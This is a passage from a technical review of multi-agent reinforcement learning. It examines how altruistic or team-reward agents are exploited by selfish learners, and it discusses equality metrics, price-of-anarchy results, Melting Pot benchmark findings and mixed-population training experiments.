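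With three selfish agents in the five-player game, there are six pairs of one contributor and one free-rider. The rewards in each pair differ by 1.0 and each pair counts twice, so the Gini coefficient is 12 / (2 × 5 × 7) = 0.17 and equality is 0.83. The same formula works for contributions.

| Selfish agents (k) | Equality of reward | Equality of contributions | Collective return × equality of reward |
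|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 1.00 | – | 5.0 |

Measuring equality of reward can help reveal a lopsided division of labour. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) trained seven agents in Cleanup to maximise the group's total reward. Only two learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. The maximum for seven agents with no negative rewards is 0.86, which occurs when one agent takes everything.

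Equality has serious flaws as a measure of free-riding, though. It rises between k = 3 and k = 4, even though the last contributor's reward halves, and it is perfect when nobody cooperates. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) shows a similar problem in simulations that compare a trained AI agent with three baseline schemes for managing a common pool. The agent produced the largest surplus, but two of the baselines had lower Gini coefficients, which indicate more equal rewards, because the coefficient is lowest after welfare has collapsed and nobody gets anything.

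The Gini coefficient also doesn't depend on which agents are rich, so a group in which the workers earn more than the idlers can have the same equality as one in which the idlers earn more. When some rewards are negative, as they can be in games with fining beams, the coefficient can fall outside its usual range of 0 to 1. Two agents with rewards of 2 and −1 have a Gini coefficient of 1.5, so their equality is −0.5.

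Equality of contributions falls steadily as selfish agents join, so it is the better warning sign here. In Cleanup, Hughes and colleagues recorded the total waste cleaned, but counting it separately for each agent would show who did the cleaning. The amount of work and how it is distributed can depend on different preferences. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022) combined an altruistic term with a fairness term, and concluded that the altruistic term got agents to contribute while the fairness term made the behaviour mutual.

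Multiplying the collective return by equality of reward, as *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* does in an additional analysis, can still hide the contributors' shortfall, just as the plain total does. At k = 3, the product is 5.8 (last column of the table), which is still above the 5.0 of an all-selfish group.

The other two measures from 2017 are sustainability, the average time at which agents collect their rewards, and peace, the average number of steps that agents spend without being tagged by a beam. Both help explain what caused a loss. Sustainability falls if selfish learners strip the apples in Harvest, because rewards then come early, and peace falls if the loss comes from fighting.

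Published numbers are hard to compare. According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, there is little consensus on how to measure cooperativeness, and many metrics suit only one task. Even the collective return may be a total, an average per agent or a rate per time step. Some scores leave out part of the group. For example, the main score in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* averages over only the tested agents.

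### Plotting cooperation against exploitability

A designer who raises λ hopes for a higher collective return and risks a larger exploitation loss. To see how much of one comes with the other, it helps to plot them together:

1. Choose a range of values of λ. The ratios that Willis and colleagues used for reward exchange correspond to 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.33, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.75 and 1, which is a reasonable set.
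2. At each value, train several all-prosocial groups and record their collective return.
3. Replace a fixed number of agents in each group with selfish learners, and record the exploitation loss of the agents that remain. The number and kind of selfish learners should be the same at every λ.
4. Plot each λ as a point, with exploitation loss on the horizontal axis and collective return on the vertical axis.
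5. Discard any λ for which another value gives a higher return and a lower loss.

An all-selfish group is also worth training, since the shortfall depends on it.

In the five-player game this plot has only two points, so no value of λ gives partial cooperation at partial risk. Below λ = 0.375 nobody contributes and the collective return is 5. The exploitation loss is 0, but only because there are no contributions for a free-rider to take. Above the threshold everybody contributes, so the return is 10 and the loss is 0.4 for each selfish agent. Raising λ from 0.4 to 1 doesn't make the agents more exploitable, because they already contribute everything at 0.4.

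Richer games allow partial cooperation. Willis and colleagues describe a public goods game in which players can contribute any part of their unit, and contributions beyond a certain amount bring a smaller return. Suppose the five-player game works the same way, with the first half of an agent's unit still returning 0.4 per unit to each player but the second half returning only 0.3. The first half is then worth contributing when λ is above 0.375, and the second half when λ is above 0.7 / 1.2 = 0.583. The losses below are for one selfish agent.

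| λ | Original game: return / loss | Graded game: return / loss |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 0 |
| 0.375 to 0.583 | 10 / 0.4 | 7.5 / 0.2 |
| Above 0.583 | 10 / 0.4 | 8.75 / 0.35 |

In the graded game, full contributors earn more than half contributors when there is one selfish agent (1.4 each versus 1.3), but less when there are two (1.05 versus 1.1). So the better λ, even for the prosocial agents' own reward, depends on how many free-riders they meet. In a game with many such increments, the plot has many small steps and starts to look like a curve. Cleanup is probably closer to this, since an agent can always clean a little more or a little less.

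Averaging over training runs can also make a sharp step look smooth. In the Harvest experiments by Willis and colleagues, the mean return at the equivalent of λ = 0.2 was 208, with a standard deviation of 231. At λ = 0.4 the standard deviation was only 45. The large spread at 0.2 suggests that some runs kept the apples growing while others collapsed. Even if each run either succeeds or fails outright, the average climbs gradually as more runs succeed. Plotting every run is therefore better than plotting only the mean.

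More altruism can even lower the collective return. Xu and colleagues trained agents in Cleanup on the logarithm of their own expected return plus a weight times the logarithms of the others'. The group with a weight of 0.7 collected the most apples. A weight of 0.2 yielded fewer, and a weight of 1 yielded the fewest, which the researchers attributed to rewards that no longer tracked what each agent did. Their episodes lasted only 100 steps and a second learning algorithm did best at 0.5, so 0.7 should not be treated as the best weight in general. Still, setting the weight as high as possible may reduce cooperation without making the agents any harder to exploit.

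### When altruism makes the group worse off

That failure came from learning, but game theorists have found that altruism can also harm a group whose members all respond perfectly to their incentives. They mostly measure this with the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In games with rewards, it is the highest possible total reward divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. In the five-player game, this ratio is 10/5 = 2 when λ is below 0.375 and 1 when λ is above it, so altruism never hurts the group in that game.

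Chen and colleagues give a game in which it does. Five players each choose one of two facilities, and each facility's users split its fixed cost equally. The first facility costs 1 and the second costs 10. Suppose all five use the second, so each pays 2.

A selfish player would leave at once, because the first facility would cost it at most 1. All five would end up there, at a total cost of 1. Now suppose the players are altruists with λ = 0.5. A player that leaves saves 1, but the four that stay have to cover its share, so their costs rise by 2 in total. The altruist counts those 2 as 1, which cancels its saving. No player has a reason to move, so the group can stay at a total cost of 10. If the second facility cost 9, each altruist would strictly prefer to stay.

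The altruists would also be stable at the cheap facility, but none of them will move there first. One selfish player is enough to get them to move. Once the selfish player has left the facility that costs 10, each of the four altruists pays 2.5. The next altruist to leave would pay 0.5, a saving of 2, while the others' combined costs would rise by 2, which that altruist counts as 1. That altruist therefore leaves, and the rest follow for the same reason. So replacing an altruist with a selfish player reduces everyone's cost.

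Congestion games, in which a resource such as a road gets slower as more players use it, show a similar pattern. For games where delay rises linearly with use and all players are equally altruistic, Chen and colleagues build on a bound that Ioannis Caragiannis and colleagues had proved, (5 + 4λ)/(2 + λ), where λ runs from 0 for selfish players to 1 for fully altruistic ones. Total delay in the worst equilibrium can be 2.5 times the minimum if players are selfish and 3 times if they are fully altruistic, while the bound on the best equilibrium improves from 2 times the minimum to 1. An altruist considers how its move would affect many other players, so it stays in more situations that a selfish player would leave, both good and bad.

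These bounds also hold for average costs over repeated play, as long as each player eventually does about as well as it could have with any single fixed choice. They are therefore relevant to learning agents, although deep reinforcement learners are not guaranteed to meet this condition. The bounds describe the worst case across a whole class of games, so the outcome in a particular game may be much better.

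Altruism does help in some classes of games. When every player picks one resource from the same set and delays are linear, the price of anarchy is at most (4 − 2a)/(3 − a), where a is the fraction of players who are fully altruistic and the rest are selfish. This bound is 1.33 with no altruists, 1.2 when half the players are altruists and 1 when all are. *Altruism, selfishness, and spite in traffic routing* (Chen and Kempe, 2008) showed that in traffic with very many tiny users, the price of anarchy is at most 1/λ on any network if everyone has an altruism weight of at least λ.

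The guarantee for traffic depends on everyone being altruistic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) compares a mix of fully altruistic and selfish traffic with all-selfish traffic. Its perversity index is the largest possible ratio of the mixed population's total delay to the all-selfish total. For linear delays, the index reaches 1.5 when exactly half the traffic is altruistic, which is higher than the worst-case ratio of 1.33 between all-selfish traffic and the optimum. The index is 1.1 when either type makes up 10% of the traffic.

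Brown's worst case has only three roads. Road A always takes 2 minutes and road C always takes 1. Road B takes 2x minutes, where x is the share of all traffic on it. Half the drivers are altruists, who can use only A and B, and the selfish half can use any road.

If everyone were selfish, half the traffic would take B and half would take C, and every trip would last 1 minute. In the mixed population, the selfish half can fill B, where the trip takes 1 minute. An altruist that joined them would also have a 1-minute trip, but it would add a total of 1 minute of delay for the other drivers. It counts both minutes, and the total of 2 is the same as for road A, so it may as well take A. All the altruists can end up on A with 2-minute trips, which raises the average delay from 1 minute to 1.5.

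The altruists' delay has doubled, but the selfish drivers are no better off, because they already had 1-minute trips. The altruists stayed off B to spare others, and selfish drivers who could have used C filled B instead. This can't happen on three parallel roads if everyone can use all of them, because the altruists would then take C. In the five-player game, each contribution raises the total however many players free-ride. But on Brown's roads, the group total falls below the all-selfish level, so a designer can't assume that someone else gains whatever the prosocial agents lose.

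## Testing trained prosocial agents against unfamiliar selfish ones

Most of the results so far come from groups whose members were all trained on the same kind of reward. The simplest way to test how prosocial agents fare among selfish ones is to stop their training, replace some of them with unfamiliar selfish agents and run a few dozen episodes. The agents don't learn during the test, so it takes very little compute compared with training. DeepMind's Melting Pot suite supplies games and ready-made unfamiliar agents for such tests, and the first large set of results came from it.

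### Setting up the test

The designer trains the prosocial group as usual, without the strangers, and then freezes it, meaning the agents' learned parameters stop changing. A frozen agent can still react to what it sees. For example, it may walk to the river when apples run short if it learned to do that in training.

The designer then decides how many unfamiliar agents to add. If the prosocial agents are in the majority, which Melting Pot calls resident mode, the test shows whether they keep cooperating alongside a few unfamiliar agents. If they are in the minority (visitor mode), it shows how they do in a population made up mostly of unfamiliar agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* gives the example of a self-driving car manufacturer, which can't know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Designers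 who face this uncertainty should run both tests.

Unfamiliar selfish agents can be scripted or trained. A script that never cooperates is enough in a simple game, but it is hard to script an agent that finds its way around a map. Melting Pot therefore trained its unfamiliar agents, which it calls bots, often by rewarding them for chosen events in the game. It chained some of the resulting behaviours together with simple rules to make, for instance, a bot that cleans only while others are cleaning. A bot built to free-ride does so reliably, but it isn't quite a selfish learner, because it would continue even where cooperating would bring it more reward. Agents from a group that trained on individual rewards are closer to selfish learners.

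The hardest test of prosocial agents uses a selfish learner that has trained against them, with their policies frozen, and learned to profit from them. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) describes a selfish agent that trained for a billion frames against partners with a range of Social Value Orientations. The training was meant to produce an agent that copes well with new partners, but the same procedure would produce a skilled free-rider.

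The prosocial agents' score with familiar partners serves as a baseline. A lower score with unfamiliar selfish agents could result from either the new partners' selfishness or their unfamiliarity. A second test with unfamiliar cooperators helps to separate the two causes. A third test, which Melting Pot calls universalisation, fills every place with copies of one agent to show whether the group depended on a fixed division of labour.

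Raw scores from different games aren't comparable, so Melting Pot rescales each one to run from 0 for the worst agent to 1 for the best. Two extra agents help set this range. One acts at random, and the other, called an exploiter, is a selfish learner that trains on the test scenario itself, with the bots already in place. The exploiter takes the tested agents' places, so despite its name it doesn't necessarily exploit anyone. In a scenario with three free-riders, for example, it is another selfish agent alongside them.

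### Why an average score can mislead

The five-player game shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a designer runs five tests. In the first, one tested agent plays with four unfamiliar contributors. In the other four, selfish strangers take one, two, three and four of the places, and tested agents take the rest. The table gives the average reward of the tested agents only, as Melting Pot's main score does. Random agents contribute half the time.

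| Strangers | Tested agents contribute | Tested agents act at random | Tested agents keep their unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 contributors | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 selfish | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 2 selfish | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 selfish | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 4 selfish | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

An exploiter would learn to keep its unit in all five tests, so the last column also shows its score. With one or two selfish strangers, the exploiter scores lowest of the three, although its score is meant to mark the top of the scale.

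After rescaling, contributors score 1 in the second and third tests and 0 in the rest, an average of 0.4. Random agents average 0.5 and selfish agents 0.6. A full group of contributors earns twice as much as a full group of selfish agents, but a designer who looked only at the average scores would conclude that contributors play worse than chance. Contributors also lose points in the first test for not exploiting the strangers.

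### The first Melting Pot results

The 2021 experiments used three learning algorithms: A3C, a standard method; V-MPO, a newer one with strong results on single-agent tasks; and OPRE, designed for games with several agents. Each had a selfish version and a team-reward version. The researchers trained each version once per game, except that they did not train team-reward agents for purely competitive games. They then tested the agents in about 85 scenarios across 21 games. On average, the team-reward agents did worse than the selfish ones.

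Some of that difference arose because the team-reward agents had never learned to play certain games well. In Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where agents carry molecules to keep reactions going, OPRE agents earned 237.9 each with a selfish reward and 5.1 with a team reward, before they met any strangers. Other scenarios, like the first test in the table above, reward exploitation. When one agent joined seven unconditional cooperators in a Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish agents earned between 21.3 and 30.9, and team-reward agents earned between 5.5 and 6.0.

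The scenarios where selfish strangers join a prosocial majority are more relevant. Each cell below gives the mean reward per tested agent for A3C, OPRE and V-MPO, in that order. The last column gives the rewards of the selfish versions when tested with the same strangers.

| Game and strangers | Team-reward agents, familiar partners | Team-reward agents, with strangers | Selfish agents, with strangers |
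|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup, 3 of 7 | 36.9 / 72.8 / 188.6 | 3.5 / 18.7 / 28.4 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 of 8 | 20.0 / 22.8 / 18.6 | 6.3 / 6.6 / 6.2 | 7.4 / 7.3 / 7.0 |
| Open Harvest, 2 of 16 | 51.2 / 64.0 / 65.7 | 16.4 / 23.7 / 24.5 | 16.1 / 16.1 / 16.2 |
| Open Harvest, 6 of 16 | 51.2 / 64.0 / 65.7 | 5.5 / 10.4 / 13.4 | 16.7 / 16.7 / 15.9 |
| Partnership Harvest, 6 of 16 | 20.1 / 39.5 / 45.3 | 21.0 / 47.6 / 52.1 | 36.2 / 36.0 / 38.7 |

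In Cleanup, only team-reward agents did clearly better than random play, because selfish agents left the river dirty and got no apples. With three free-riders present, the team-reward agents earned 74% to 91% less than among familiar partners, but still more than they would in an all-selfish group. The rescaled score does not show this loss, since V-MPO's 28.4 counts as a perfect 1 because no other agent did better, and the exploiter earned 0.

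In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two defectors among eight players were enough to push team-reward agents' earnings below the 7.1 to 7.3 that selfish agents earned among themselves. The rules of this version make defectors especially harmful. Players collect tokens for cooperating or defecting, and when two players meet, their tokens determine the payoffs. The player with the lower payoff then leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. The winner keeps its tokens, so a defector that beats one cooperator can go straight on to the next.

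Open Harvest shows the same reversal as the five-player game. With two selfish strangers, the team-reward agents earned more than selfish agents did in their place, either slightly or clearly depending on the algorithm, but with six they earned less. These strangers also fired their beams often, so over-harvesting wasn't the only cause of the loss.

In Partnership Harvest, most of the apples are in rooms with two entrances, so two agents can defend a room together. Six hostile strangers didn't lower the team-reward agents' returns there, and the selfish agents' returns rose above their training level. Perhaps the strangers' beams kept enough players off the map for the apples to recover.

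### Exploitation or unfamiliarity

The Prisoner's Dilemma experiments include the control with unfamiliar cooperators. When two unconditional cooperators joined six team-reward agents, the tested agents earned 13.7, 11.9 and 13.8, well below their scores among familiar partners. This loss was 39% to 67% as large as the loss with two defectors, depending on the algorithm, so exploitation alone does not explain the loss with defectors.

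The division of labour matters more in Cleanup. The test draws its agents at random from the trained group, so it can leave out the ones that had learned to clean. When copies of a single V-MPO team-reward agent filled all seven places, they averaged only 13.5, less than team-reward agents earned alongside three free-riders. But when five team-reward agents played with two bots that clean only if at least two others do, the tested agents earned 271.7, more than among familiar partners. So breaking up the trained group doesn't always ruin cooperation, and free-riding probably explains a good part of the fall to 28.4.

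In two games, A3C and OPRE learned about equally well with a selfish or a team reward, but the choice of reward made a large difference in tests. In Stag Hunt, A3C agents earned 29.8 with the selfish reward and 26.0 with the team reward among familiar partners. When one of them joined seven hare hunters, the selfish version earned 28.6 and the team-reward version 6.6, while random play earned 1.3. In Bach or Stravinsky, two players get a reward only if they make the same choice, but each prefers a different one. A3C earned 10.8 in training with the selfish reward and 10.2 with the team reward. Among seven players who always chose Bach, the selfish version earned 8.3 and the team-reward version 1.9.

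*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* attributes this to defectors exploiting the team-reward agents, which had learned only cooperative strategies. The payoffs don't fit this explanation very well. In this Stag Hunt, a hare hunter gets 2 whatever its partner does, so it gains nothing extra from meeting a stag hunter. Bach or Stravinsky has no option to defect, and a mismatch leaves both players with nothing. The A3C team-reward agent also scored lower than the selfish one among seven stag hunters (20.9 against 34.2), where nobody was exploiting it. It seems more likely that team-reward agents had trouble adapting to what strangers did, whether or not the strangers cooperated.

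Measuring the unfamiliar bots' rewards would help settle such questions, since exploitation should raise them. The 2021 analysis of these rewards covers only scenarios where the tested agents were not in the majority, so it doesn't show how much the three free-riders in Cleanup gained. In the scenarios it covers, bots earned more on average with team-reward agents than with selfish ones. In Chicken, their mean reward rose sharply, but rewards were slightly less equal, probably because only some bots found a prosocial partner to exploit.

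### Melting Pot 2.0 and the contest

Agapiou and colleagues expanded the suite to more than 50 games and 250 scenarios. They also retuned the algorithms and trained each version three times per game instead of once. Their Cleanup scenarios again include one in which three free-riders join four tested agents. The researchers suggest that all four tested agents should clean at the same time, so that apples grow faster than the free-riders can eat them and some are left when the cleaners return to the field.

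In another scenario, three tested agents visit four altruists that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat. Eating is the visitors' best choice, both for themselves and for the group's total. An agent that keeps cleaning loses reward and helps nobody. In the 2021 version of this scenario, the team-reward agents earned 380.3, 290.7 and 354.5, and the selfish agents earned 91.5, 330.6 and 280.5. The team-reward agents could therefore benefit from other agents' work, and two of the three earned more than their selfish counterparts.

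The overall results of Melting Pot 2.0 were similar to those of 2021. Team-reward agents did worse on average, but they alone learned to play Cleanup significantly better than chance. They also had the best results in the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt, and the open and partnership versions of Harvest. Stag Hunt was one of the two games where team-reward agents had come close to random play in 2021, so the new result shows that their earlier failure wasn't an unavoidable effect of team rewards. Retuning, changes to the scenarios, and a new step that rescales rewards during training could all have contributed to the improvement.

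Agapiou and colleagues also warn that the rescaled scores can mislead. With three free-riders in Cleanup, the exploiter again did no better than random play, which inflates the other agents' scores. In Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour reduces that player's reward by 2, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent seemed successful, although none had learned to cooperate.

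One improvement in open Harvest is a pair of scenarios that each add two over-harvesting strangers to a group of five tested agents. The strangers fire their beams readily in one scenario and never in the other. Comparing the two shows how much of a loss comes from missing apples and how much from fighting.

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues) reports on a 2023 competition that used the Melting Pot suite to test cooperation with new partners. Twenty-three teams took part, and the final round had 51 scenarios they hadn't seen. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that 26 submissions averaged 1.20, on a scale where 1 is the score of the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline. But the winner used a hand-written policy for specific games, so its score is weak evidence of what prosocial training can achieve.

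To find out where the high scores came from, Tešić and colleagues estimated how well each submission did when a scenario required a given social ability, such as reciprocity or forgiveness, and when it didn't. The organisers had already labelled each scenario with the abilities it required. The top submissions stood out most in scenarios that required none of them. Some lower-scoring submissions did better at reciprocity, at following conventions and in scenarios with prosocial newcomers.

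This evidence is limited because some abilities appeared in only a few scenarios and the researchers kept only seven of the 16 labels. The labels for teaching and sanctioning (punishing) also applied to exactly the same scenarios, so the analysis can't show whether a submission was good at punishing free-riders. Still, a high overall score is clearly only weak evidence that agents can resist exploitation.

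### Mixing two trained populations

For their Schelling diagrams in SocialJax, Guo and colleagues also tested frozen agents and averaged the results over 30 episodes. These tests give a designer a more direct answer than most Melting Pot scenarios do, because the strangers are actual selfish learners, their number varies, and the diagrams show what both types earn.

The results also help explain how a selfish agent profits. In open Harvest, the team-reward agents tended to hold back when a selfish agent was stripping the patches, which left the selfish agent more to eat. In Coop Mining, several agents have to work together to mine gold, but any agent can mine iron alone for a smaller reward. The cooperators mostly ignored the iron, so a selfish agent could collect it with little competition.

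The map's layout can limit the damage selfish agents do. In closed Harvest, the apples are in two separate rooms, so a lone selfish agent that has emptied one room has to find the entrance to the other. It took more than one selfish agent to hurt the others severely there, whereas one was enough in open Harvest. A designer who can't change the agents may still be able to reduce the harm by dividing up the resource.

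Researchers still test agents with unfamiliar partners. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses Melting Pot to test an agent that adjusts its policy to the behaviour it observes in others. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) tests language-model agents with unfamiliar partners.

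### What frozen agents can't show

A frozen selfish agent can't learn to exploit the partners it meets, so it may be a much weaker free-rider than one that keeps learning. In Cleanup, selfish A3C agents earned 91.5 each when placed with the four altruists. The exploiter, which used the same algorithm but trained with those altruists, earned 722.6, almost eight times as much. The ordinary selfish agents had trained in groups where nobody cleaned, so they had hardly any apples to practise collecting. A test that uses only such agents as strangers can underestimate how vulnerable a prosocial population is to free-riding.

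Frozen prosocial agents can't learn to resist either. In the five-player game, this makes no difference for altruists with λ = 0.5, because they would keep contributing anyway. It matters for agents with a target angle of 45°, whose target is for their own reward to equal the others' average. Suppose five of these agents have learned to contribute, and two unfamiliar selfish agents then replace two of them. In a frozen test, the remaining three keep contributing and earn 1.2 each. If they kept learning, each would face two free-riders, and an agent with this target does better to stop contributing at that point. All three would then keep their unit and earn 1.0 each, and the group total would be 5 instead of the 8 in the frozen test.

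With three selfish strangers, freezing has the opposite effect on the agents' own reward. The two remaining agents earn 0.8 each in the frozen test, but would earn 1.0 after learning to stop contributing. A frozen test can therefore make prosocial agents look either better or worse off than they would be after more learning.

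## Training prosocial and selfish learners together

If both kinds of agent keep learning, the selfish ones can learn to profit from the prosocial ones, and the prosocial ones can adjust. A selfish learner may also start to cooperate because its partners do, which can't happen when policies are frozen for testing.

### Choices in setting up a mixed group

Selfish learners can join an established prosocial group or train alongside prosocial learners from the start. In an established group, they find cooperative partners from the first episode. If everyone starts untrained, the selfish learners spend their early training among partners that act more or less at random, and they may settle into a habit before their partners learn to cooperate. Researchers have mostly trained both kinds together from the start, so their results are weaker evidence about newcomers to a population that already cooperates.

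Whether groups stay fixed also affects what agents learn. In a fixed group, one agent can become the permanent cleaner. If groups change between episodes, each agent has to learn behaviour that works with many partners.

How well an agent copes with changing groups depends on whether it can recognise selfish partners. Suppose six of a population of 30 are selfish learners, and the five-player game is played in random groups. The prosocial agents have a target angle of 45°, so each does better to contribute if at most one of its partners free-rides and to keep its unit otherwise. About 18% of a prosocial agent's groups contain two or more selfish partners. An agent that recognises them can keep its unit in those groups. An agent that doesn't must follow the same rule in every group, and contributing brings it 8° closer to its target on average. With a large enough penalty weight, it therefore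 contributes everywhere, even in the groups where it would do better to keep its unit.

The same information can also help a selfish learner, which could cooperate with partners that respond to it and free-ride on the rest.

### A prosocial partner in the Stag Hunt

Prosocial agents fare best when their selfish partners have a reason to follow them. In *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017) asked whether a designer who controls only one of two learners should make it prosocial. In their basic game, both players get 2 if they hunt the stag together, and a player that forages gets 1 whatever its partner does. A player that hunts alone gets a lower reward, g, which the researchers varied.

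Two selfish learners often end up foraging, although both would earn more by hunting. Each hunts only if it is confident enough that the other will. If g is −2, hunting does at least as well as foraging on average only when the partner hunts at least 75% of the time. An agent with less confidence than that forages, which makes its partner less confident too, and eventually both stop hunting.

Their prosocial agent maximises (1 − q) × own reward + q × partner's reward, where q = 0.5 corresponds to an altruism weight λ of 1. Write h for the reward from hunting together, c for foraging while the partner hunts and m for foraging together. The agent then prefers to hunt if it expects its partner to hunt with a probability of at least

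p* = ((m − g) − q(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

With g = −2, raising q from 0 to 0.5 lowers p* from 75% to 37.5%. Joint hunting is the best outcome for both players, so prosociality never makes it less attractive, and a higher q only widens the range of starting beliefs from which the pair ends up hunting. This is the core of their proof that making either player more prosocial helps.

At q = (m − g)/(c − g), the threshold reaches zero and the agent is willing to hunt whatever it expects its partner to do. For the textbook Stag Hunt with payoffs of 4, 0, 3 and 1, this gives q = 1/3, or λ = 0.5, which matches the self-interest level. But in their basic game c equals m, so the formula gives q = 1, which describes an agent that doesn't value its own reward at all. A lone hunter doesn't help a partner that forages, because the partner gets 1 either way. The prosocial agent's extra reason to hunt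 is that foraging would hurt a partner that hunts, so it needs to see some chance that its partner will hunt.

When they trained pairs of learners on this game, one prosocial agent raised the chance of joint hunting almost as much as two did, but didn't guarantee it. The prosocial agent's own reward also rises, because both players earn 2 instead of 1 when they hunt together. A designer who cares only about that agent's reward can therefore have a selfish reason to make it prosocial.

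With five players, the result depended on who was connected to whom. Each agent chose one action and played it against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents are connected only to a central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that everyone hunted. In a fully connected network, a single prosocial agent had little effect.

The two-player thresholds suggest why. With g = −2, a selfish agent needs three-quarters of its neighbours to hunt. An outer agent in the star has only one neighbour, so it should hunt as soon as the centre does. A prosocial centre needs two of its four neighbours to hunt, one fewer than a selfish centre. In the full network, every selfish agent needs three of its four neighbours to hunt, so one prosocial agent is too few.

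In a third five-player game, each agent chose how much effort to put in. Effort reduced the agent's own payoff, and the lowest effort in the group determined what everyone got back. The agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained pairs on small grid games with deep reinforcement learning. In a game they call Harvest, which differs from the apple game of the same name, picking a young plant gives the picker a reward of 1, while picking a mature plant gives both players 2. Having one prosocial agent helped in this game because untrained agents often pick mature plants by accident, and once one agent waits for plants to mature, the other can easily learn to wait.

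In the grid version of the Stag Hunt, making only one agent prosocial helped very little. The stag chases whichever agent is nearest, so an untrained agent often runs into it alone and loses reward. Even a prosocial agent then learns to stay away, which leaves its selfish partner with no one to hunt with, even if it would have followed. When both agents were prosocial, each had a reason to join a partner that was in danger, and they did better.

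All of this requires a partner that learns. The team-reward agent that scored badly among seven hare hunters in Melting Pot's Stag Hunt was playing with bots that couldn't change their behaviour. Peysakhovich and Lerer advise playing selfishly against partners that don't adapt enough, and warn that a prosocial agent may be exploited in social dilemmas other than the Stag Hunt.

### Populations with a range of Social Value Orientations

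McKee and colleagues also trained populations whose agents differed in their concern for others, 80 in each of two games, HarvestPatch and Cleanup. Like the uniform populations described earlier, each had 30 agents playing in random groups of five, but the agents' target angles came from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives the mean collective return followed by equality of reward.

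| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 90° | 1,553 / 0.29 | 564 / 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 / 0.90 | −0.1 / 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 / 0.94 | 2.0 / 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 / 0.95 | 6.3 / 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 / 0.91 | 319 / 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 / 0.76 | 1,939 / 0.87 |

In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean of 75° earned more than three times as much as uniform altruists and shared it far more equally. At a mean of 60°, the standard deviation across populations was 335, larger than the average return, so some of these populations probably did well while others hardly cooperated. In HarvestPatch, by contrast, uniform altruists had the highest total reward, but it was distributed very unequally.

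The inequality arose because uniform altruists split into many workers and a few agents that collected the apples. The workers kept working even when the make-up of their group changed radically, so a selfish learner could easily exploit them.

To find out which agents did the work in a mixed population, the researchers ran 100 more episodes with one successful population from each game, both with a mean target of 75° and a standard deviation of 7.5°. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets cleaned significantly more waste. They also tended to clean less reactively, leaving for the river while they could still see apples. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch, and they kept farther away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches.

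In both games, the more altruistic agents, those with higher targets, also had higher observed angles, which means they earned less relative to their partners. The less altruistic agents therefore benefited from the others' work, although they also did some of it.

The 75° results do not show that prosocial populations can absorb selfish learners, because those populations contained hardly any. Even with the widest spread of targets, only about one such population in ten would include an agent with a target below 45°, and an agent near 0° would be extremely rare. The populations with a mean of 15° did contain agents close to selfish, but their Cleanup returns were about zero. The results support variety among fairly altruistic agents. McKee and colleagues varied the mean and spread of the targets, but never added a fixed number of selfish learners to an altruistic population.

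### Moral and selfish learners that choose partners

In *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) included both fully selfish agents and agents that were worse than selfish. They trained populations of 16 agents for 30,000 episodes, with 20 runs per population. In every episode, each agent chose a partner and played one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with it. Two cooperators got 3 each and two defectors got 1 each. If only one player defected, it got 4 and the cooperator got nothing. When choosing a partner, an agent saw every other agent's last move but not its type. When playing, it saw only its partner's last move.

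The selfish agents trained on their own payoffs. The four prosocial types each had a different training reward.

| Type | Training reward for one game |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian | own payoff + partner's payoff |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting on a partner whose last move was to cooperate, otherwise 0 |
| Equality | 1 − (difference between payoffs / sum of payoffs) |
| Kindness | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 |

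The utilitarian agent has a team reward for two players. The deontological and kindness agents' rewards depend on certain acts, not on anyone's payoff. They therefore aren't prosocial in the sense used so far, but a selfish partner can exploit them in the same way. Four antisocial types have roughly opposite rewards. For example, an aggressive agent gets 5 for defecting, and an anti-utilitarian agent is rewarded for minimizing the total payoff.

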